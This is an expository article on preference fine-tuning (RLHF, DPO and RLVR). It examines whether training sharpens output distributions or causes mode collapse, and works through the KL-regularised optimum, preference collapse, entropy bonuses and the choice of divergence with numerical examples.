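# Rich-get-richer dynamics and sharpening in preference fine-tuning

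## Preference fine-tuning and the meaning of sharpening

Preference fine-tuning is the stage of training in which a large language model learns from judgments about which of several outputs is better. It follows earlier stages that train the model to imitate text. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the success of ChatGPT. Models trained this way follow instructions well and write polished answers, but they also repeat themselves. If a user asks one of them for a story twenty times, the stories will often be very similar.

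Some of this loss of variety is intended, because a model that stops giving wrong answers gives fewer different answers. The worry is that training may also raise an output's probability partly because it was already high, regardless of the output's quality. The gap in probability between two equally good answers would then grow, and the one that started out rarer could vanish. Researchers have linked that possibility to repetitive writing, overconfidence, and models that stop exploring unusual solutions. Stating the worry precisely requires explaining how a model assigns probabilities and what each training method optimises.

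### How a model assigns probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of "funky", which splits into "fun" and "ky". At each step the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that sum to one:

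$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The odds between two options depend only on the difference between their logits. Logits of 2 and 1 give odds of about 2.7 to 1, and so do logits of 12 and 11. Raising both logits by the same amount doesn't change these odds, even if it takes probability from other options.

The system draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the output. The probability of a whole output $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

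$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi$ is the policy, the reinforcement-learning name for the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs. Whole outputs have tiny probabilities. If every token of a 200-token answer had probability 0.9, the answer would come up less than once in a billion samples. In practice, then, the odds between outputs matter more, or the total probability of a family of similar ones.

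Users can concentrate a model's outputs without training by lowering the temperature. This divides every logit by a number $\tau$ below 1, which is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) contrasts this with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each *whole output* to a power $\alpha > 1$.

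Lowering the temperature and sharpening the distribution over complete answers can even move an answer's probability in opposite directions. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Perhaps" with probability 0.6 and "Yes" with probability 0.4, and that "Perhaps" has two equally likely continuations while "Yes" has only one. The three complete answers have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the "Yes" answer is the most likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities and renormalizes them, which raises "Perhaps" to 0.69 and lowers the "Yes" answer to 0.31. Doing the same to the probabilities of the complete answers raises the "Yes" answer to 0.47. The results differ because temperature rescales the probabilities at each token separately, regardless of how the probability divides among later tokens.

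### The training pipeline and its objectives

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, and a base model continues text without any particular inclination to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might carry on with "What is the capital of Germany?" Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training on example answers, with the same loss as pretraining:

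$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Minimising this loss makes the examples more probable. The method has no way to express that one answer is better than another, and comparison data supply exactly that. Developers sample two answers to a prompt, usually from the SFT model, and ask a person to pick the better one. To turn such choices into numbers they generally assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden reward $r$ and the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference:

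$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic curve. Equal rewards give an even split, and a reward gap of 1 means that 73% of raters choose the better answer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. With $y_w$ for the answer a rater preferred and $y_l$ for the rejected one, its loss is

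$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

RLHF in the narrow sense is the next step. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average score. Nobody wants the highest average score at any price, though. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the danger with two answers that divide raters 51 to 49. A reward model that captures this split perfectly gives the first answer a reward about 0.04 higher, and a policy that maximises reward alone will give the first answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

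$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over outputs drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy favours outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among outputs that the reward model can score accurately, and it guards against collapse onto single high-reward answers. Xiao and colleagues accept that some regularisation is necessary but argue that this particular penalty passes the reference model's imbalances to the trained policy.

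RLHF involves several networks and constant sampling, and it is awkward to run. Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO) as a simpler route to the same goal. Their method drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

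This is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The loss falls as the gap in this quantity between the preferred and rejected answers widens, even if the preferred answer's own probability does not rise.

Where a program can check the output, no human judgment is needed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) pays 1 for, say, a correct final answer or a passed software test and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, at that time with a trained reward model as the scorer. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

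$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the sample was drawn, and clipping keeps any one update from going too far. The advantage matters most here. If one output in a group of four is correct, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If three are correct, each gets about +0.58 and the single failure gets about −1.73. A group whose outputs all succeed or all fail contributes no reward signal.

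RLVR is not strictly preference training, and Lambert treats it as a separate stage. It is still relevant here because it shares RLHF's basic objective and because a checker determines which outputs are equally good, whereas human judgments of this are always open to dispute. RLHF and GRPO are both on-policy, meaning they learn from outputs that the current policy has just sampled. Lambert notes that people working on DPO often use the term more loosely to include data from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

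Current models are trained with several of these methods in sequence. According to Lambert, the 2022 InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 example answers, then a reward model trained on 33,000 prompts, then RLHF on 31,000 more. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples and a million preference pairs, and ended with a small run of RLVR. By 2026, several laboratories were training separate specialist models with heavy reinforcement learning and then distilling them into one student, which learns from its teachers' assessments of its own outputs. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open family whose reasoning model went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. So when a commercial model is repetitive, it is rarely obvious which step caused it.

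### Three answers, and four ways to lose variety

The commonest measure of variety is entropy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it to diagnose what it calls diversity collapse, and defines it in the standard way:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over $N$ outputs has entropy $\log N$, and one that always gives the same output has entropy zero.

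Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, C. Before training, the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The table shows four distributions it might have after training.

| | A (good) | B (good) | C (wrong) | Odds of A to B | Entropy (nats) | KL from the start (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.5 to 1 | 1.03 | 0 |
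| Error removed | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 2.5 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Error removed, A pulls ahead | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Error removed, B takes over | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.33 | 1.19 |
| All probabilities squared | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 6.25 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

Removing the error lowers entropy from 1.03 nats to 0.60 but leaves A 2.5 times as likely as B. This loss of entropy is unobjectionable, and it is not sharpening. Sharpening is a change that widens the odds between likelier and less likely outputs *of equal quality*. The move to 0.9 and 0.1 is sharpening because A was already likelier than B and the odds between them grew from 2.5 to 9. The definition is limited to outputs of equal quality because developers want a policy to learn to prefer better answers to worse ones, however lopsided the odds become.

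When B takes over, the policy is just as concentrated as in the row above, with the same entropy of 0.33 nats, but it now favours the answer that was initially less likely. A bias towards outputs that were already likely did not cause this change. A researcher who recorded only entropy before and after training could not tell the two outcomes apart. The KL divergence from the starting policy does distinguish them. It is 0.46 nats when training exaggerates the original order and 1.19 nats when training reverses it, because reversal moves the policy further from the reference.

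Squaring every probability is pure sharpening, because it uses no information about quality. B loses the most, with its share nearly halved. The wrong answer, which started out more likely than B, keeps most of its share, and its odds relative to B rise from 1.5 to 2.25. Pure sharpening improves accuracy only to the extent that the likely answers are also the right ones.

Mode collapse is an end state in which nearly all the probability lies on one or a few kinds of output. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes it as a policy that focuses on a small set of high-reward responses while suppressing equally valid alternatives. Both the takeover by B and sharpening, if carried far enough, lead to mode collapse. High accuracy does not prevent it. In a toy setting with three correct tokens, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that under GRPO the total probability of being correct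 stayed high while the policy collapsed within the correct set.

Rich-get-richer dynamics are a property of the training process, and the term covers any update rule under which an output gains more because it is already more probable. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits the idea into two biases. Correct outputs that are already more probable are more likely to be reinforced, and they gain more probability when they are. The second bias doesn't necessarily cause sharpening. In the row where only the error disappears, A gains 0.21 and B gains 0.09 simply because A was larger, but the odds between them stay the same because both gains are proportional to current probability. To widen the odds, an update has to give A a more than proportional gain or reinforce A more often, which means adding more to A's logit than to B's. A rich-get-richer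 update rule may also produce no significant collapse if it runs only briefly or against a strong KL penalty.

Under a correctness check, A and B receive the same reward and therefore, if they turn up in the same group, the same GRPO advantage. The reward gives no reason for the odds between them to change, so any change must have another cause. The comparison is harder outside toy settings because long outputs rarely recur word for word. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures variety over all of a model's outputs and over the correct ones alone. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained among the correct outputs, compared with only 38% on MBPP, a programming test. The rest of the drop was in variety among errors, which is no loss. The drop among correct outputs is genuine narrowing, but its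 size does not show whether the outputs favoured at the end were also the favourites at the start.

### Variety of tokens, of wording and of meaning

The example treats A and B as two distinct answers. Real outputs are not labelled as the same or different, and a model's outputs can vary at one level while repeating at another.

The lowest level of variety is the spread of the next-token distribution, which is what most entropy figures report. Variety of wording is how many different words and phrases appear across a set of complete outputs. Variety of meaning is how much those outputs differ in what they express, such as the plot of a story or the method of a proof. Karouzos and colleagues measured wording by counting distinct word sequences, and meaning by the average distance between sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations that place texts with similar content close together.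 On a creative-writing task, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 varied more in wording than its base model (0.80 versus 0.23) but less in meaning (0.20 versus 0.54).

Next-token entropy can stay high even when a model's stories all converge on the same ending. A commenter on the forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* illustrated this with an anecdote from OpenAI, where researchers had accidentally trained a model too hard for positive sentiment and found that its stories all ended up at wedding parties. Each story might reach the wedding by a different route, with plenty of uncertainty at every token.

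In the image generation models that *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) examines, a preset noise schedule fixes the policy's entropy, so training cannot change it. The images nevertheless converged on a narrow range of looks. The entropy of a model's random choices is thus weak evidence about the variety people notice in its outputs, and researchers who claim that training has or has not preserved diversity need to state which of the two they measured.

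### Sharpening as a way to improve a model

Another literature uses "sharpening" for something desirable. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any process that tilts a model towards responses with a higher "self-reward", a score computed from the model itself without outside feedback. The paper's main example is the log-probability $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, for which the ideal result is a model that always returns its most likely response.

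Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely complete response is intractable in the worst case. A model may therefore contain good answers that ordinary sampling rarely produces. Huang and colleagues tested this idea by sampling 50 responses per question and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. For some model-task pairs, they also trained the model on its own selected responses and saw improvements there too.

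The two meanings overlap, but Huang and colleagues do not require the responses that gain and lose probability to be equally good. They hope that likelihood tracks quality, so that favouring likely responses also favours good ones. In the three-answer example, their procedure would end with A at 1, which counts as a success by their standard because A is correct. Sharpening in the narrower sense concerns B's fall to 0. If the wrong answer had started at 0.5 instead, the same procedure would have settled on that answer.

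The debate over what reinforcement learning does for reasoning has since come to include whether likelihood tracks quality well enough. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) describe the "distribution sharpening hypothesis" that such training mainly concentrates a model on outputs to which it already gave a reasonable probability, and adds little that is new. They compared training small models on task reward with training them on the base model's own log-probability. Task reward gave steady gains. Training on log-probability helped at first and then became unstable, largely because the probability of a short output is a product of fewer factors and so tends to be higher. One Qwen model that had reached about 63% on a set of competition mathematics problems ended the run below 20%. On harder problems, picking high-likelihood outputs at inference time did worse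 than ordinary sampling. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match the power distribution closely and obtained noisy gains, limited to certain models and tasks.

So a model's own probabilities carry some information about which answers are right, but not enough to replace a reward. If RLVR only sharpened the model, it should have performed like the log-probability runs, but it performed better. This comparison doesn't show how much sharpening RLVR also does.

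### Where the worry came from

Reinforcement learning had a reputation for narrowing behaviour long before language models. The concern spread among people working with these models after November 2022, when janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). The post compared davinci, a GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, the tuned model nearly always replied that there is no one answer to the question, in almost the same words, and it often assigned more than 99% probability to a single next token. When janus altered a reply partway through and let the model continue, it frequently returned to the same closing sentence.

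When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The tuned model strongly preferred 97, and its ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to the base model's. This was mode collapse but not sharpening, because training had not turned the base model's slight favourite into a strong one. If training had merely acted like a lower temperature, raising the temperature should have restored the variety, but it did not. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon broke down into nonsense without first straying far from the stock answer.

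The original title wrongly attributed mode collapse to RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF and apologised for helping to spread the belief that it had. According to a commenter's summary on the update, OpenAI's documentation described the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Another commenter had asked OpenAI's Jan Leike about the source of those outputs and was told that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. This data could therefore have given text-davinci-002 the habits of an earlier RLHF model, although nobody outside OpenAI could check.

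A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found that the fixation on 97 was gone. It tested only four prompts and found no consistent ranking by entropy among the base, supervised and RLHF models. A commenter objected that the RLHF model was by far the most monotonous of them at writing poetry, which token entropy would not measure. These results show that supervised training alone can collapse a model, and that repetitive output is poor evidence of which training method caused it, but they do not rule out RLHF as a cause.

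A policy that starts with A at 0.5 and B at 0.2 might finish with them at 0.9 and 0.1 for several reasons. The objective may be the cause, if the policy that maximises it exactly has larger odds of A over B than the reference model had. The raters may be the cause, if they prefer text that sounds familiar and so scored A above B when neither was better. Even if the objective and the raters are neutral, the gradients may not be, because the size of an output's update depends on how probable it already is. Training on the model's own samples could also be the cause, because B appears in fewer of them than A does, and a good answer with a probability of one in ten thousand will usually not appear in a group of 64 at all.

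## What the training objective asks for at its optimum

The KL-regularised objective has exactly one optimal policy, given by a short formula. We can therefore calculate before training how strongly the objective favours some outputs over others. The formula assumes that the network can represent any distribution over outputs and that training finds the true maximum, but neither assumption holds exactly. It also describes only the optimum, so real updates may or may not keep to the odds it gives during training.

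### Deriving the target

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ moves the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution but doesn't sum to one. Let $Z$ be its sum over all outputs. Dividing by $Z$ gives the target distribution,

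$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, so the objective reaches its maximum only at $\pi^*$, where the KL divergence is zero. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by solving the same formula for the reward, which produces the log-ratios in DPO's loss.

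$Z$ runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. It cancels, though, in the odds between two outputs:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the target is the updated belief.

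### Equal rewards leave the odds alone

If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the target keeps the reference odds between them, whatever the value of β. In the three-answer example, the reference probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for the wrong answer C. If a checker gives A and B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, the target probabilities at β = 1 are 0.62 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.14 for C. At β = 0.1, they are 0.71 for A, 0.29 for B and about 2 in 100,000 for C. A is 2.5 times as likely as B in the reference and at both values of β.

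When rewards are exactly equal, the target therefore keeps the relative probabilities of the reference model, so the objective does not require sharpening. A reward model that scores familiar text higher would break this condition. The objective does not raise B's relative probability either. If the reference model gives one correct answer a thousand times the probability of another, so does the target, and lowering β does not change that ratio.

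Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the target policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct outputs as β falls towards zero. Of all the policies that are never wrong, this limit is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence. Convergence is fast because the odds of a correct output are $e^{1/\beta}$ times what they are under the reference model. If the reference model is right 1% of the time, the target policy at β = 0.1 is right 99.6% of the time.

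Some RLVR recipes drop the penalty, which sets β to exactly zero. The objective is then just the average reward, and every policy that is always correct scores 1. A policy that always gives A therefore ties with one that splits its answers evenly among the correct ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* points out that the optimisation dynamics alone determine which of these policies training reaches.

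A small positive β can favour collapse even under equal rewards if the network cannot represent the ideal policy. Dymetman illustrates this with five outputs, three of them correct, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. The ideal policy would give those three 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Suppose the network can represent only two policies. The first stays close to the ideal proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. The second is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single correct output. The second policy scores higher once β drops below about 0.064, because its extra accuracy then outweighs the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Dymetman picked both policies by hand, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in large language models.

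### Unequal rewards and the size of β

Human preferences are rarely exactly tied. If raters prefer A to B 60 to 40, the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. If the reference model gives A 80% and B 20%, the target odds at β = 1 are 4 × 1.5 = 6, which gives A about 86%. At β = 0.1 the reward factor becomes $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and A gets 99.6%. The table shows A's share in the target for this reference model and two others.

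| β | Reference 80–20 for A | Reference 50–50 | Reference 80–20 for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80.6% | 51.0% | 20.7% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 60.0% | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 69.2% | 36.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 98.3% | 93.5% |

At β = 0.1 the reference model has little effect on the target, which gives A over 93% even when the reference model favours B four to one. This is close to mode collapse, but it happens because the small β amplifies a mild preference, and the output that was likelier beforehand gets no extra advantage. At β = 1 the reference model has a large effect, and it contributes more to the 86% than the raters' preference does.

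The values of β that developers use can be far smaller. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) treats 0.001 as common. With that β, if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other in the target distribution. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the target as dividing β by ten.

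*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same target but reaches the opposite conclusion, that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, because every output with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. The probabilities do stay above zero, but an output that is less probable by a factor of $10^{43}$ will never appear in a sample.

At some β between the extremes, the optimal policy gives a preferred but unfamiliar output the same probability as a familiar one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 100 possible tokens. One group of tokens had reward 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and another had reward 1 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts a crossover at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policies switched from the familiar group to the higher-reward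 one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

### The case for preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues argue that this objective is biased against minority preferences, and that the fault lies in the reference model's place in the formula. They start from a standard for success. On questions of taste, they hold, a model should give each answer in proportion to its exponentiated reward:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

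In preference matching, a model's response probabilities match the distribution of raters' preferences. If raters split 60 to 40 between coffee and tea, a matched model suggests coffee 60% of the time when those are the only options.

Next comes the target formula, which for two answers turns into a product of shares:

$$p_{\text{RLHF}}(A) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(A)\,p_{\text{reward}}(A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A)\,p_{\text{reward}}(A) + p_{\text{ref}}(B)\,p_{\text{reward}}(B)}$$

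At β = 1, $p_{\text{reward}}$ is the raters' split, and the example gives 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or 86%. This calculation already uses a perfect reward model, so better data or a larger reward model would not bring the figure down to 60%. The excess comes from $p_{\text{ref}}$. Stopping training early reduces the bias only because the policy has not yet reached the biased target.

The argument also depends on reference models being lopsided in practice. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses in experiments with two open language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model's share for one of the two responses was very often close to 0 or 1. The reward model's shares were more evenly spread. In the limit where the reference share is exactly 0 or 1, the product formula leaves it there regardless of the reward, which they call preference collapse.

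The measurement calls for some caution because the authors suspect that length explains much of the imbalance, since longer responses nearly always have lower probabilities. A short answer recommending coffee may be a million times likelier than one particular long answer recommending tea. That doesn't make tea a rare recommendation, because the probabilities of its many long answers add up. Lopsided odds between two texts are therefore weak evidence of lopsided odds between two opinions. The name also calls for some caution, because where the reference share is already 0 or 1, the objective preserves an earlier collapse.

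Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL penalty with another of the f-divergences, a broad family of distance measures that includes KL, does not remove the bias. The reward factor changes shape but still multiplies the reference share. The result is also worse in one respect, because even a perfectly even reference model no longer yields the raters' split. Only the KL penalty turns rewards into exponentials, the form the Bradley–Terry model requires.

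### Matching preferences with an entropy bonus

Their remedy is to drop the reference model and look for a bonus $R(\pi(y))$, added to the reward, whose optimum is the matched policy. At any optimum, the derivative of $\pi(y)\,[r(y) + R(\pi(y))]$ with respect to $\pi(y)$ has to be the same for every output. In a matched policy the reward equals $\log \pi(y)$ plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

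$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log \pi + c$$

Integrating and then dividing by $\pi$ yields

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The constants do not affect which policy is best. The remaining term is $-\log \pi$, whose average is the policy's entropy. So the only regulariser of this kind that matches preferences is an entropy bonus with weight 1. This is equivalent to a KL penalty at β = 1 towards a reference model that gives every possible text the same probability.

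When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, the model stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step, was 2,343, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48.

Such a failure is likely because nearly all possible strings are gibberish. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. For one sensible answer to be as probable as all the gibberish combined, its reward would have to be about 108 higher, whereas a 60–40 preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41. No reward model trained on comparisons between readable answers learns to score gibberish that low. The KL penalty avoids the problem because the reference model already gives those strings almost no probability.

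Xiao and colleagues therefore built a conditional version. It applies the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold, and keeps the usual KL penalty for the rest. They measured success by the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's splits on pairs of responses. On Llama-2-7B, the conditional version lowered this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 at β = 1, with a smaller improvement at β = 0.1, from 1.53 to 1.33. On OPT-1.3B, it lowered the divergence from 1.16 to 0.68.

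Closer matching did not increase variety. In the runs behind the headline figures, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.85 to 1.71 on OPT-1.3B, and the responses more than doubled in length. The paper suggests that the threshold concentrates the policy on responses that are already likely under the reference model. If so, the fix brings back some of the favouritism it was meant to remove.

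### Should a model reproduce the spread of preferences?

A policy that gives A 86% of the time is biased only if we accept the matching standard, under which it should give A 60% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues motivate the standard with a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that always gives the majority preference would mislead it. Researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents need similar information. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) finds that optimising for human preferences reduces coverage of human behaviour, compared with giving equal weight to the same human-written responses.

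But that result also counts against preference matching. How often people would write an answer is different from how often they would prefer it to another. Most people may prefer a witty reply to a dull one even though few would come up with it, so a model that matched the reward model perfectly would still not respond as people do. And the restaurant chain could ask the model to estimate the split, which doesn't require the model's own recommendations to vary in the same proportions.

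When users see a single recommendation, a matched model satisfies fewer of them than a model that always gives the favourite. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, always giving A satisfies 60% of them. A matched model gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so it satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. If users instead see two independent drafts and keep the one they like, the matched model satisfies 76%, while always giving A still satisfies 60%. The value of spread therefore depends on how people use the model, which no regulariser can measure.

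It also matters why raters disagree. A 60–40 split may mean that two groups have settled tastes, or that everyone wants the same thing but finds it hard to judge which answer provides it. The Bradley–Terry model assigns both cases the same reward gap. Matching the split is defensible in the first case, but in the second it reproduces the raters' mistakes. Xiao and colleagues partly accept this point and require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer, but their regulariser cannot distinguish those prompts from others.

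The contrary view is that the reference model belongs in the formula. On the Bayesian reading, 86% is what one should believe after combining a prior of 80% with evidence that favours A by 1.5 to 1. The collapse of OPT-1.3B into gibberish shows that the prior contributes grammar, relevance and most of what makes a text worth reading. The argument is weaker when both answers are fluent and sensible. The reference model's 80–20 split may then reflect only which phrasing is shorter or more common on the internet, and common phrasing is not evidence that an answer is better. Ideally, a developer would use the prior to tell sense from nonsense but not to choose among good answers.

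### Why forward KL does not fix the target

A common explanation of lost variety blames the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the reverse KL divergence, which has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution. Forward KL swaps the arguments to $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ and has a reputation for covering every peak. GX-Chen and colleagues derived the target for a forward penalty:

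$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

The constant $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. When two outputs have equal rewards, their denominators are equal, so their odds are the same as in the reference model, just as under the reverse penalty. When rewards differ and β is small, $\Lambda$ is just above the highest reward, and the best output gets nearly all the probability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) separately reaches the same conclusion and gives a bound. If the best strategy's reward exceeds all others by at least $\Delta$, the other strategies' combined probability is at most β/Δ times what it was under the reference model.

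The forward target concentrates more slowly than the reverse target as β shrinks. In the 60–40 example with an 80–20 reference model, the forward target gives A about 85% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1, compared with 86% and 99.6% for the reverse target. As β shrinks further, B's share falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially under the reverse penalty. Even with the forward penalty, B's share is close to zero at β = 0.001.

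Other researchers still hold that the divergence matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls it a neglected key to diversity collapse in RLVR. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that RL reduces variety because it implicitly minimises a reverse KL divergence to its target, which concentrates the model on some of the target's likely regions at the expense of others.

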